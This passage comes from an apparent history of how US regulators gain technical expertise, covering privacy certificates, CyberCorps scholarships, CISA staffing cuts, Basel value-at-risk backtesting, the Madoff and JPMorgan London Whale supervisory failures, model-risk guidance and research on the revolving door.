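The regulation requires "expert knowledge of data protection law and practices" but does not name any examination. The IAPP had offered one since 2004, when it launched its main certificate, the Certified Information Privacy Professional, which now has separate versions for different jurisdictions. Candidates answer 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours. They need no degree or experience, and they keep the certificate by taking 20 hours of further training every two years. Other IAPP certificates cover managing a privacy programme, privacy technology and, most recently, AI governance.

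The usual objection is that the main certificate measures knowledge of rules more than knowledge of systems. Someone who passes the American version should be able to explain when a breach law requires a company to notify its customers. That depends on whether an intruder obtained the data, and passing the exam does not show that someone could read a server log or question the engineer who did. Lawyers can therefore qualify without learning how a database works. The IAPP's technology certificate partly answers the objection, but it requires a separate exam that data protection officers are not obliged to take.

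Security has a stricter certificate, the Certified Information Systems Security Professional, which dates from 1994. It requires an exam and five years of paid work in the field, although a degree can replace one of those years. The patent bar can be even stricter about technical training because registration is compulsory, whereas anyone may call themselves a privacy professional. A voluntary certificate has to stay easy enough for people to want it, but it also spreads fast. Within 20 years the IAPP had given tens of thousands of people a shared vocabulary, which the universities had not done.

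### Scholarships in exchange for service

The government needed technical staff more than it needed people who knew the rules, and from 2000 it tried to train its own. CyberCorps: Scholarship for Service pays for up to three years of a cybersecurity degree. Students at Oregon State University also received a yearly stipend of $27,000 as undergraduates or $37,000 as graduate students, according to the university's *CyberCorps Scholarship for Service*. In return, recipients have to work in government cybersecurity, or in a few related jobs, for as long as they held the scholarship. If they do not start within 18 months of graduating, the grant can become a loan.

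The programme, which the National Science Foundation runs with the government's personnel office and the Department of Homeland Security, began with 31 students in 2001. By October 2025 it had enrolled 6,146 and produced 5,341 graduates, according to the foundation's *2025 SFS Biennial Report* (2026). It spent about $72 million in fiscal year 2025. Agencies can hire the graduates without the usual competition. Of their supervisors, 72 per cent rated them better than colleagues in similar jobs, though supervisors who had chosen to recruit from the programme may have been inclined to rate its graduates favourably.

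NSF puts the placement rate at 95.3 per cent, which is too flattering. The figure is 4,724 graduates with jobs out of 4,959, and the smaller number leaves out nearly all of those still looking. If the programme had 5,341 graduates, the rate was

4,724 ÷ 5,341 ≈ 88 per cent.

Even this is approximate, because NSF's total for those still looking is 410, while its yearly figures add up to 210.

Of the 4,724, about 42 per cent went to the armed forces and other parts of the Defense Department (now the War Department), including 846 to the National Security Agency. Very few went to regulators. In 24 years the FTC hired 12 CyberCorps graduates and the FCC and the SEC hired 4 each, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, a bank regulator with its own pay scale, hired 57. A scholarship programme can bring technical people into government but place few of them in the agencies that enforce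 technical law.

Retention is harder to judge. Of 440 graduates who had finished their service between one and eight years earlier, nearly half had stayed in their first position for less than three years. But NSF counts a move to another post at the same agency as leaving, so some of them may still be in government.

The bargain broke down in 2025, when the Trump administration froze hiring. CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them* reported that agencies withdrew job and internship offers. Students faced having their grants, often worth six figures, turned into debt, and more than 200 of them organised to seek a remedy. Organisers cancelled the job fair due in January 2026, and its planned October replacement never took place. Nextgov/FCW's *OPM to pursue ‘mass deferment’ of deadlines for CyberCorps students* (2025) reported that the personnel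 office planned to defer the deadlines, which would postpone the debts but not create any jobs.

In April 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the main civilian agency for defending government networks, cancelled its summer internships for cyber scholarship students. It had told applicants at a February fair that it would have 100 internships, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*. The personnel office said at the time that it was confident of placing nearly all eligible students within a couple of months.

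Weeks later, the programme began requiring new students to acquire AI skills. The agencies told universities by email that students without them "will not be employable" in two or three years. Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026) reported that the same email suspended the target of placing 70 per cent of graduates in federal jobs. Students about to graduate took the email badly. CyberScoop's *Trump officials are steering a cybersecurity scholarship program toward AI* reported one as saying that almost all their universities had discouraged the use of AI. NSF replied that the requirement applied to future students, who would learn the skills during their degrees.

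The White House asked for $21.7 million for the CyberCorps scholarship programme in both 2026 and 2027. Congress gave it $63 million for 2026, according to CyberScoop's *CyberCorps is adapting to AI. The budget isn’t keeping up* (2026), an opinion piece by two supporters. The main problem is that students bear the risk if the government stops hiring, and scholarship money does not solve it. Some students proposed awarding a scholarship only when a job exists for its holder, which would make the programme smaller but allow applicants to trust it.

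### Special pay, and the cuts at CISA

In 2014 Congress also allowed Homeland Security to hire cybersecurity staff outside the General Schedule, the federal pay scale, and in November 2021 the department launched its Cybersecurity Talent Management System. The system assesses applicants' skills and sets pay accordingly, at levels meant to compete with private employers, according to HSToday's *Cybersecurity Talent Management System Rule Advances New DHS Cybersecurity Service*. Most salaries could go as high as the vice-president's, $255,800 that year.

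The department hoped to fill about 150 posts in 2022, but the first hire took six months. ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program* reported that, about a decade after Congress acted, the system had produced 345 job offers and 189 employees. Hysen, the department's chief information officer, said that hiring had been slower than expected. Seven years passed between the law and the launch because the department had to design its own tests, pay levels and personnel rules. A special pay authority is of little use until an agency has built such a system, and others may then want to use it too. Nextgov/FCW's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement, part of the same department, was using the system to hire technology staff for its deportation work.

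By then CISA, one of the agencies for which the department had designed the system, was losing people far faster than the system had ever hired them. About 1,000 had left by June 2025, months after the new administration began its cuts (Geller, 2025, *CISA workforce cut by nearly one-third so far*). The agency's staff fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 in the latest reported total (MeriTalk, 2026). In August 2026 Democrats in Congress asked GAO to investigate how the cuts had affected the agency's work, writing that little was known about how it had replaced the knowledge it lost (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*).

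The administration has since decided to rebuild CISA. In June 2026 the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that the department would restore the agency's workforce over about a year once it had a new director. But the administration's budget for 2027 would remove nearly 900 more posts. In September CISA had roughly 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). If all of them joined and nobody left, the agency would have about 2,640 people, or 80 per cent of its strength in January 2025.

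CISA is also about to take on more legal work. It has mostly advised companies, but under a 2022 law it is finishing a rule that will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Its staff will have to decide which incidents count and whether a company's account is complete, but many of the people who would have known what to ask left in 2025.

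## Financial supervisors learn to check firms' risk models, 1989 to 2026

American bank regulators have long had two advantages over the FTC. Their examiners can enter a bank and read its records without suspecting wrongdoing, and the agencies can pay their staff well above the ordinary civil service scale.

Congress extended the pay rule across the bank regulators after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when hundreds of lenders that mostly financed homes collapsed. The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which supervised them, paid its examiners less than other bank regulators did and could not get permission to hire enough of them. In 1985 its chairman, Edwin Gray, moved the examiners onto the payroll of the regional Home Loan Banks, which could pay more, but by then lenders had already made many of the bad loans. A 1989 banking law abolished the Board. It also let the Office of the Comptroller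 of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and several related agencies set pay outside the General Schedule, and required them to keep their pay comparable with one another's. The Federal Reserve already set its own pay. These agencies are funded by fees, insurance premiums and the Federal Reserve's earnings, so unlike the FCC, they can hire without waiting for Congress to pass a budget.

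### Banks ask to use their own models

In the early 1990s large banks began to use a single figure, value at risk, to sum up the risk of losses across thousands of positions in bonds, currencies and shares. Value at risk is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days. In one common method, the bank applies the price changes of each of the last 500 trading days to its current holdings and ranks the 500 results. If the fifth-worst is a loss of $10 million, the bank's one-day value at risk at the 99 per cent level is $10 million, because losses were that large on only 1 per cent of the days. The figure does not show how large the losses on the worst of those days could be.

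Supervisors make banks hold capital, meaning money from shareholders that can absorb losses. The Basle (now Basel) Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from the major economies agree on minimum standards, proposed a standard formula for trading risk in April 1993. According to the Committee, the industry asked to use its own models instead. The Committee agreed in January 1996, on condition that supervisors approved each model and that banks met "strict qualitative standards". For example, the staff who ran the model had to be independent of the traders, and managers had to use its results in running the bank. American regulators consulted on a similar rule in 1995 and adopted it in September 1996 (Federal Register 1996).

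The rule worked in three steps. Suppose the bank's one-day figure stays at $10 million. The Committee wanted capital to cover ten days, and it let banks convert one figure to the other by multiplying by the square root of ten:

$10 million × 3.16 = $31.6 million.

The bank then multiplied the average of its last 60 daily figures by at least three:

$31.6 million × 3 ≈ $95 million.

If yesterday's figure on its own was higher than this, the bank used that instead.

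The multiplier of three was a judgement. According to GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital*, some argued that a bank that could prove its model accurate should have a multiplier of one. The counterargument was that even an accurate model estimates losses over a bad fortnight, while capital must last through a long or severe crisis.

In 1995 two Federal Reserve economists, Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, suggested a way for supervisors to avoid judging banks' models. Each bank would name the most it expected to lose in a quarter, hold that much capital, and pay a penalty if it lost more. Supervisors would only have needed to read the bank's accounts, but the penalty would have come when losses had already weakened the bank. Regulators consulted on the idea and did not adopt it, so they still needed a way to judge banks' models.

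### Counting the bad days

Their main tool was the backtest, which the Committee set out in the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day the bank compares its actual result with the value at risk it had calculated the evening before. A loss larger than the figure counts as an exception. Every quarter the bank adds up the exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. A correct 99 per cent model should produce

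250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions.

Chance alone can produce more exceptions. If each day is independent of the others, the probability of no exceptions in 250 days is 0.99 to the power of 250, or 8.1 per cent. The probabilities of one, two, three and four exceptions are 20.5, 25.7, 21.5 and 13.4 per cent. These five probabilities add up to 89.2 per cent, so a correct model will have five or more exceptions about 10.8 per cent of the time.

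The Committee divided the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions put a bank in the green zone, where the multiplier stays at 3. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier normally rises in steps, to 3.4, 3.5, 3.65, 3.75 and 3.85. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier is 4. The bank in the example would need $95 million in the green zone, about $115 million with seven exceptions and about $126 million in the red zone.

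The next table uses the Committee's probabilities to show the results for models with different levels of coverage. When a model has 97 per cent coverage, the bank's losses exceed the model's figure on 3 per cent of days instead of 1 per cent.

| True coverage | Exceptions expected | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.7% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
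| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

About one correct model in nine therefore falls in the yellow or red zone, while about one in eight models with 97 per cent coverage falls in the green zone. If a bank's daily results follow a normal distribution, 97 per cent coverage means reporting 1.88 standard deviations instead of the 2.33 needed for 99 per cent, which makes the bank's risk look about a fifth smaller than it is.

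No threshold would have eliminated both kinds of mistake, because a lower one would penalise more good models and a higher one would pass more bad ones. The Committee admitted that the test is weak with only a year of data, but it preferred an imperfect rule to leaving everything to supervisors' judgement.

The penalties were meant to take away the gain from an understated figure, and they nearly do. A bank with a 97 per cent model would have an average multiplier of about 3.63 if its supervisor applied every increase. Its reported risk would be 1.88 ÷ 2.33 = 0.807 of the true figure, so its capital would be proportional to

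3.63 × 0.807 ≈ 2.93.

A bank with a correct model occasionally has enough bad days by chance to raise its capital multiplier, which averages about 3.05. The bank that understates its risk would still hold about 4 per cent less capital than the honest one. This calculation assumes normally distributed results, but real markets have more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts.

In the yellow zone, supervisors had to use judgement, but they presumed that the increase applied unless the bank proved that it was not warranted. The Committee listed the explanations that a bank might give. An overseas office's positions might be missing from the system, or a computer might be dividing by 250 when it should be dividing by 225, and the increase should apply for errors like these. The model might be too crude for some product, or markets might have moved more than anyone expected. A trader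 might also have changed position during the day, which the model was not designed to cover, so the Committee urged banks to run a second backtest on the results they would have had if they had not traded that day. A supervisor has to understand both the model and the trading desk to judge these explanations. The official with the virology report from the start of this history would face a similar list of explanations after a poor test result.

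Later evidence suggests that banks mostly overstated their risk in calm years. In a 2008 study of Canada's six largest banks, Pérignon, Deng and Wang found 2 exceptions in 7,354 trading days, when accurate 99 per cent models should have produced about 74. The backtest had no zone for models that overstated risk, although such models give managers little idea of the real risk. When the crisis came, exceptions arrived in clusters, and the Swiss bank UBS reported 29 in 2007. Because the test looked back over a year, it was by then confirming losses that everybody could already see.

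The Committee lists the 1996 document as superseded. The Committee's newer standard bases capital on the average loss in the worst 2.5 per cent of cases, which addresses the complaint that value at risk ignores the size of the worst losses. Supervisors still count exceptions and sort them into three zones.

### Examiners inside the banks

Supervisors needed people who knew the banks and people who knew the mathematics to apply these rules. The OCC and the Federal Reserve kept resident examiners at the largest banks all year, where they read internal reports and went to meetings. Many had begun by checking loan files. The OCC also built up the Risk Analysis Division, a group of doctoral economists who visited banks with the examiners to review particular models.

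Examiners who spend years inside one bank learn a great deal, but they can also begin to see things as the bank does. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the crisis. The people Beim interviewed described examiners who deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up inside the New York Fed. In 2013 foreign supervisors whom the OCC had invited to review its work questioned whether its examiners should keep offices in the banks.

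### The SEC gets better pay and misses Madoff

The SEC had no resident examiners and, until 2002, no special pay authority. GAO reported in 2001 that 15 per cent of the SEC's lawyers, accountants and examiners had left in the previous fiscal year, more than twice the rate for similar jobs across the government. In January 2002 Congress let the SEC match the bank regulators' pay. In 2003 it let the agency hire accountants, economists and examiners without the usual civil service competition, which had been slow. Turnover then dropped below 10 per cent. Higher pay probably explains much of the drop, though the stock market slump had also reduced the number of private jobs available.

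The SEC was therefore better equipped when it examined Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange who was running a Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with later investors' money. ABC News' *SEC mishandled Madoff probes, agency watchdog says* reported that the SEC's inspector general found the agency could have uncovered the scheme at any time from June 1992. Madoff confessed in December 2008.

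*Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), written by consultants for the SEC Office of Inspector General, goes through two of the examinations step by step. In 2003 a hedge fund manager had sent in a detailed complaint that raised the question of whether Madoff was trading at all. The Washington team that took it up specialised in market oversight and decided to look only for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders), because that was what it knew. The team planned to ask the National Association of Securities Dealers, the brokers' self-regulatory body, for trading records but never sent the request.

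The New York office opened its own examination in 2005, and its staff first learned of the Washington one that May, from Madoff. Neither team included the SEC's specialists in investment advisers, who, managers later admitted, would have known to verify the returns and check who held the assets. The examiners also did not understand how the firm settled its supposed trades, and they did not follow up when Madoff gave contradictory accounts of the trading strategy. In May 2006 Madoff attributed the firm's returns to "gut feel" for the market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Madoff’s lies weren’t scrutinized*, and investigators did not pursue this either.

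Comparing the customers' account statements with an independent record of trades would probably have been enough to expose the fraud, as the consultants found when they did it. According to the inspector general's full investigation, one investment fund's statement for January 2005 showed about $2.5 billion in shares of large American companies in its account with Madoff. The clearing house, which keeps the central record of who holds what, recorded less than $18 million for Madoff's firm.

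None of this needed a doctorate. Like the McKesson & Robbins auditors, the examiners had mistakenly trusted the paperwork. The SEC had raised pay and kept more of its staff, but it had not decided which skills each examination needed.

Some of the remedies therefore changed procedure. The examinations office accepted all 37 of the report's recommendations, including that examiners verify a sample of trades with an independent third party and that managers choose teams for expertise rather than availability. Half the examination staff were to hold a relevant professional certificate within three years, and more than 300 were already training as fraud examiners. Certificates were the easiest reform to count, but sending the letter in 2004 would have helped more than having certified examiners.

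### The SEC hires economists

In September 2009 the SEC set up a Division of Risk, Strategy, and Financial Innovation, its first new division since 1972. It brought the agency's economists and risk analysts together under Henry Hu, a law professor who specialised in derivatives. The SEC renamed it the Division of Economic and Risk Analysis in 2013, and by the mid-2010s it had more than 100 staff, including several dozen economists with doctorates. The SEC's enforcement division also formed specialist units in 2010 and hired people from the industry to advise them.

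One early project aimed to catch frauds like Madoff's. Economists and examiners compared hedge funds' reported returns to find any that were suspiciously high or smooth, and investigators followed up the outliers. In December 2011 the SEC announced fraud charges against several fund managers as a result of this work. The screening method needed few resources. Harry Markopolos, an investment professional in Boston, had in effect applied it to Madoff's figures years before, and began sending the SEC his results in 2000.

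A court ruling gave the SEC's economists more influence over its rules. In 2010 the SEC had made it easier for shareholders to nominate company directors. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011) the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down because the agency had weighed the costs and benefits badly. The next year the SEC's lawyers and economists issued joint guidance under which economists would take part from the earliest stage of drafting, since economists who join late can only defend whatever number the lawyers have already chosen. EPA's lawyers had learned the same lesson from dealing with paper mills.

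### Model validation, and how it failed at JPMorgan

The Basel backtest covered only trading models. By the 2000s, banks also used models to approve loans, price complicated securities, spot money laundering and plan for recessions, and many of these could not be checked against results every day. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued guidance on these models, known as SR 11-7. It set out model validation, an independent check that a firm's quantitative model does what the firm says it does.

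Under SR 11-7, a bank kept an inventory of all its models. Developers documented each model in enough detail for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked and where it might fail. People who had not built the model examined its theory and data, compared its output with real results where they could, and continued to monitor it. The bank reviewed every model at least once a year. The central idea was "effective challenge", which required reviewers to have the expertise to find faults, the independence to report them and enough standing in the bank to get changes made.

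The supervisor's job changed as a result. A resident examiner could not rebuild a bank's hundreds of models, but could pick a few, read the validators' reports and ask how the bank had responded to their objections. This requires interactional expertise, and an examiner without it may be satisfied by lengthy documentation alone.

Less than a year later JPMorgan, whose staff had helped to popularise value at risk, changed the model it used to calculate that measure for its Chief Investment Office. The office invested the bank's spare deposits and had built up an enormous position in credit derivatives, contracts that pay out when borrowers get into trouble. Other traders called the man in London who made many of the trades "the London Whale". In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit several days running, and senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved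 a temporary increase. When the new model took effect at the end of the month, the office's reported value at risk fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million, according to a 2013 report by the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The position kept growing, and the bank eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

The bank's own task force published its findings in January 2013. The person who built the new model had never built a value-at-risk model before. It ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff moved data between them by copying and pasting. The task force also found an error in the calculation of how much a price had changed. The spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new values, and it divided by their sum. Suppose the price of insuring a bond moves from 100 to 110. The correct change is

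10 ÷ 105 = 9.5 per cent,

and the spreadsheet gave

10 ÷ 210 = 4.8 per cent.

Because the sum of two numbers is always twice their average, dividing by the sum instead of the average halved every movement and made the market look half as volatile. In 1996 the Basel Committee had also used a computer dividing by the wrong number as its example of an error in a model's basic integrity.

JPMorgan's model review group approved this model without comparing its results with the old one's, reasoning that the new model was more sophisticated and so its answers should be better. The group was formally independent, but the business wanted the model quickly, partly because a lower value at risk would reduce the capital the position required. The bank went back to the old model in May, after about three months, and corrected the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to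 $129 million. A backtest that counts exceptions over a year could hardly have caught the error in that time.

The OCC had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank had told them it had breached its limits and that a new model would lower its measured risk, and that the examiners did not follow up. It also blamed the bank for omitting important information about the portfolio from its reports to the OCC. The bank changed its model within days of breaching a limit, which ought to have been an obvious reason to call in the doctoral economists. If an AI company rewrote a test just as its newest model approached a threshold, an official would have the same reason to ask for that model's result on the old test.

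In 2014 the Federal Reserve's inspector general reviewed the Fed's supervision of JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office. Supervisors in New York had noticed the office's risks some years earlier and planned to examine it, but never did. A reorganisation in 2011 then replaced much of the team, and the new supervisors did not learn what their predecessors knew. The inspector general recommended better handovers, so that knowledge of a bank would not depend on one or two people. In 2013 JPMorgan paid about $1 billion in penalties to American and British regulators.

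### Lighter guidance in 2026

The three main federal bank regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, after fifteen years, and replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the main ideas, including effective challenge, the model inventory and documentation, but gives banks more freedom in how they apply them.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
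|---|---|---|
| Which banks | Banks of all sizes at first | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Which models | Quantitative methods in general | Complex ones only, and no generative or agentic AI |
| How often to review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Use before validation | An exception that needed extra controls | Acceptable for an urgent business need, with extra care |
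| Who validates | People independent of the developers, often with separate managers | Rigour matters more than the organisation chart |

The regulators also wrote that supervisors would not criticize banks for failing to comply with the guidance. A 2021 rule had already stopped examiners from citing a bank merely for breaching guidance, so this was a smaller change than it sounds. Examiners can still act if poor control of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. But many banks had treated SR 11-7 as compulsory, and their validators could point to it when a business unit wanted to skip a step. Validators now have a weaker argument for their budgets. The case for the change is that banks were spending a lot of expert time on small models, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) presents it as a move to a risk-based approach.

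The regulators' point that organisational separation does not guarantee rigour matters more than the loss of the yearly review. They are right, since JPMorgan's reviewers were separate and still failed. But examiners can verify separation much more easily than rigour, so under the new guidance they need to know more than before to reach a confident judgement.

The regulators left out generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast. A bank that uses a language model to draft credit assessments therefore has to rely on its general risk controls. KPMG, the accounting and consulting firm, noted that the regulators plan to ask for public comment on how banks use AI models. Bank supervisors have more experience judging private models than any other American public body, but they haven't yet said how they would judge generative and agentic AI.

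### The Federal Reserve builds its own models

The 2008 crisis also led the Federal Reserve to stop relying solely on banks' calculations. In early 2009, investors did not believe the large banks' accounts of their own losses. More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists spent about ten weeks estimating what 19 large firms would lose in a deep recession. They questioned the banks' estimates, compared them across firms and adjusted them. The results, published in May, showed that ten firms needed to raise a total of about $75 billion, and investors largely accepted the figures.

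Annual stress tests followed, and the Federal Reserve developed its own models for them. Banks submit detailed data on their loans and trades, and the Federal Reserve's economists calculate the losses. Since 2020 the results have directly affected how much capital each large bank must hold. Because banks don't supply the models, they no longer have an incentive to understate risk in them. This approach requires far more staff than checking banks' own models, and an error in the Federal Reserve's model can distort the results for every bank at once.

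For years the Federal Reserve kept the details of its stress-test models secret so that banks could not arrange their holdings to suit the test. Banks complained that they could not contest capital requirements based on models they had not seen. Their trade associations sued in December 2024, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing the models and taking comments on them. Amateur radio operators had won a similar argument against the FCC over the power-line studies. Bank supervisors have a reason for secrecy that the FCC did not, because a bank that knows the formula can find assets whose risk it understates. Publishing the questions used to test AI models creates the same problem, because developers can train their models on them.

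### Vacancies at well-paid agencies

Special pay has not been enough to keep vacancies low at bank regulators. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervised Signature, found in its own review that an average of 40 per cent of the positions in its New York group for large banks had been empty or filled by temporary staff since 2020. The FDIC pays more than most of the government, but the 1989 law only directs financial regulators to match one another's pay, and in New York they compete for staff with banks, hedge funds and consultancies.

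The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank was just as critical. The Fed's supervision staff had shrunk by 3 per cent between 2016 and 2022, while the banking industry's assets grew by 37 per cent. The review also described another convenient change of model. When the bank's calculations showed too much exposure to rising interest rates, managers changed an assumption about how long customers would leave their deposits, which lowered the reported risk without changing the actual risk. Supervisors had found problems with how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they were slow to make it act. Understaffing and hesitation explain this delay better than ignorance does.

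The evidence that higher pay helps agencies recruit and keep staff is therefore fairly favourable but limited. The SEC kept more of its people after 2002, and the OCC and the Federal Reserve could hire economists whom the FCC could not afford. But private hiring was weak in the years when turnover fell, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall was due to pay. Higher pay also does not protect posts when a government decides to cut them. The SEC shrank from about 5,000 employees to about 4,200 in the months before May 2025, mostly because people took offers to leave. That October the Federal Reserve told staff in its Washington supervision division that it would cut the division from around 500 posts to about 350 by the end of 2026.

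## Researchers measure the revolving door, 2011 to 2026

After the 2008 crisis and the Madoff fraud, some members of Congress suspected that financial regulators had been timid because they hoped for jobs in the industry. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 ordered GAO to study departures from the SEC, and around the same time economists began to collect data on what officials had done before they left.

The researchers had little earlier work to build on. In 1986 Jeffrey Cohen reported that FCC commissioners who later took jobs in the industry had voted with it more often during their final year in office. But the FCC had had only a few dozen commissioners, and the influence of a future job is hard to separate from that of party politics. Economists have since cited Cohen's article both for and against the idea that commissioners leaned toward the industry.

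### What each hypothesis predicts

According to the quid pro quo hypothesis, officials go easy on firms that might hire them. This does not require a deal, since an official may simply avoid annoying potential employers. According to the schooling hypothesis, firms hire former officials for their knowledge and ability, so officials work harder and take on difficult cases to learn the rules and get noticed.

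Suppose a bank examiner will leave in two years to work for Bank A. If the quid pro quo hypothesis is right, we would expect the examiner to treat Bank A more gently than other banks, and more gently than a colleague who plans to stay would, especially while banks are hiring. If the schooling hypothesis is right, we would expect the examiner to be at least as tough as the colleague, and toughest when the next employer has the most use for expertise. Even then, regulation could be poor, because officials might favour complicated rules that firms would later pay them to explain.

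Counting departures cannot show whether employers hire former regulators for their softness or for their skill. Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* reports that former SEC staff filed 789 notices in five years saying that they would represent someone before the agency, but the number would be the same in either case. Comparing officials who leave with those who stay is better but can still mislead. A bank may hire an examiner who always thought that banks were over-regulated, in which case the job offer did not cause the leniency. The most convincing studies compare how the same official treats a future employer and everyone else, or look for a change in conduct when the rules on leaving change.

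### Evidence that officials work harder

Bank regulators were the first large group that economists tracked. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected 34,064 CVs that current and former staff of federal and state regulators had posted on a professional networking site. They also counted the harshest public orders each federal agency issued in each state and year, such as orders that force a bank to sell assets. Slightly more officials left for private jobs when enforcement was heavy, whereas fewer should have left if banks rewarded softness. The link between enforcement and people joining the regulators was about six times as strong, probably because agencies were hiring to deal with troubled banks.

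Lucca and his colleagues admitted that this was a naïve test. The data cannot show whether any examiner went easy on a particular bank. When enforcement is heavy, many banks are also in trouble and need people who understand the orders, so they would want to hire former officials whatever those officials had done earlier.

The CVs are more informative about retention. About 88 per cent of people who joined a bank regulator in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with 64 per cent of those who joined two decades later. Staff with a postgraduate or law degree left about two years sooner than the rest. The 1988 figure may be too high or too low because it covers only people who were still active enough in 2013 to have a CV online.

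In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (2014), deHaan, Koh and colleagues used court dockets, which name the lawyers on each case, to match 336 SEC lawyers to 284 civil suits over false accounting filed between 1990 and 2007. By 2011 about 31 per cent of the lawyers had left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal charges, and whether the SEC sued the chief executive personally. They did not use the SEC's win rate because 93 per cent of the cases settled.

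As a group, the lawyers who left differed from the others only in obtaining larger damages in cases that produced any. But lawyers who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC were tougher on all three measures. Compared with joining the median firm, joining one at the 75th percentile for this kind of work was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of a suit against the chief executive. The schooling hypothesis predicts this, because those firms have the most use for a good securities lawyer.

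The scale is crude, since the median firm had defended one of the cases in the sample and the firm at the 75th percentile had defended two. There were also some signs of favours, as enforcement was weaker on certain measures among lawyers who worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, and among those who joined firms with many SEC alumni. The most serious gap is that the data begin when the SEC files a suit, so they would omit any investigation that a lawyer persuaded colleagues to drop. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, told The New York Times that he did not dispute the findings but doubted that one study could track every way the revolving door might affect the SEC.

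The lawyers who left for specialist firms may have been tougher because they were trying to impress those firms, or because they were more skilled. DeHaan and colleagues think the reason matters little for policy, since the SEC got better results either way, but it does matter for exit rules. If the hope of a job makes people work harder, the agency would lose some of that effort by banning such jobs. If law firms pick the best people, a ban might keep those lawyers at the agency longer, or it might stop them from joining.

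Shive and Forster's *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (2017) reports that the number of top executives with regulatory experience at each financial firm rose by 24 per cent between 2001 and 2015. Emery and Faccio's *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* reports that 31 per cent of the 994 firms in its sample had at least one such executive or director. On the day a firm announced such a hire, its share price rose about 0.6 per cent relative to its industry. Both hypotheses predict a rise, because investors would welcome either a friend of the regulator or a competent risk manager.

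The changes after the hire fit the schooling hypothesis better. In the following quarter the firm borrowed less, and firm-specific swings in its share price shrank by about 7.5 per cent of their average size. Nothing similar happened when a firm hired from an agency that did not regulate it. Public penalties and fines were barely lower in the two years before and after the hire. However, bank supervisors do much of their work in confidence, so favours could have gone unseen. A regulator might also have pressed the firm to improve its controls, and the hire might have been one of the results.

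In *Navigating the Revolving Door*, Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang (2025) traced the careers of senior federal regulators from college graduation onward. Those who had moved between public and private jobs enforced more strictly and managed more complex regulations than those who had not. This compares different people, and agencies may give their hardest work to officials with outside experience.

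### Evidence that officials do favours

Credit rating agencies are private companies, but their analysts face much the same temptation to favor future employers, and their ratings can be checked against later defaults. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia compared analysts' ratings of companies they later joined with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts rated their future employers too generously, but they did not inflate their ratings of other companies. The effect was modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in ratings.

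In a 2020 paper, Elisabeth Kempf studied analysts at Moody's who left for investment banks. In *The Job Rating Game* (2019), a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, she pointed out that banks might hire analysts as a reward for favours or because they were the most accurate. The analysts who left for banks were more accurate overall than their colleagues. On average they rated their future employers' securities no differently from other securities, but according to ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, their performance on those securities began to deteriorate in their last year at Moody's.

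The two studies conflict less than they seem to. An analyst can attract employers by being accurate on many ratings and still be generous to one of those employers shortly before leaving. An average over all the analyst's ratings would hide the favour.

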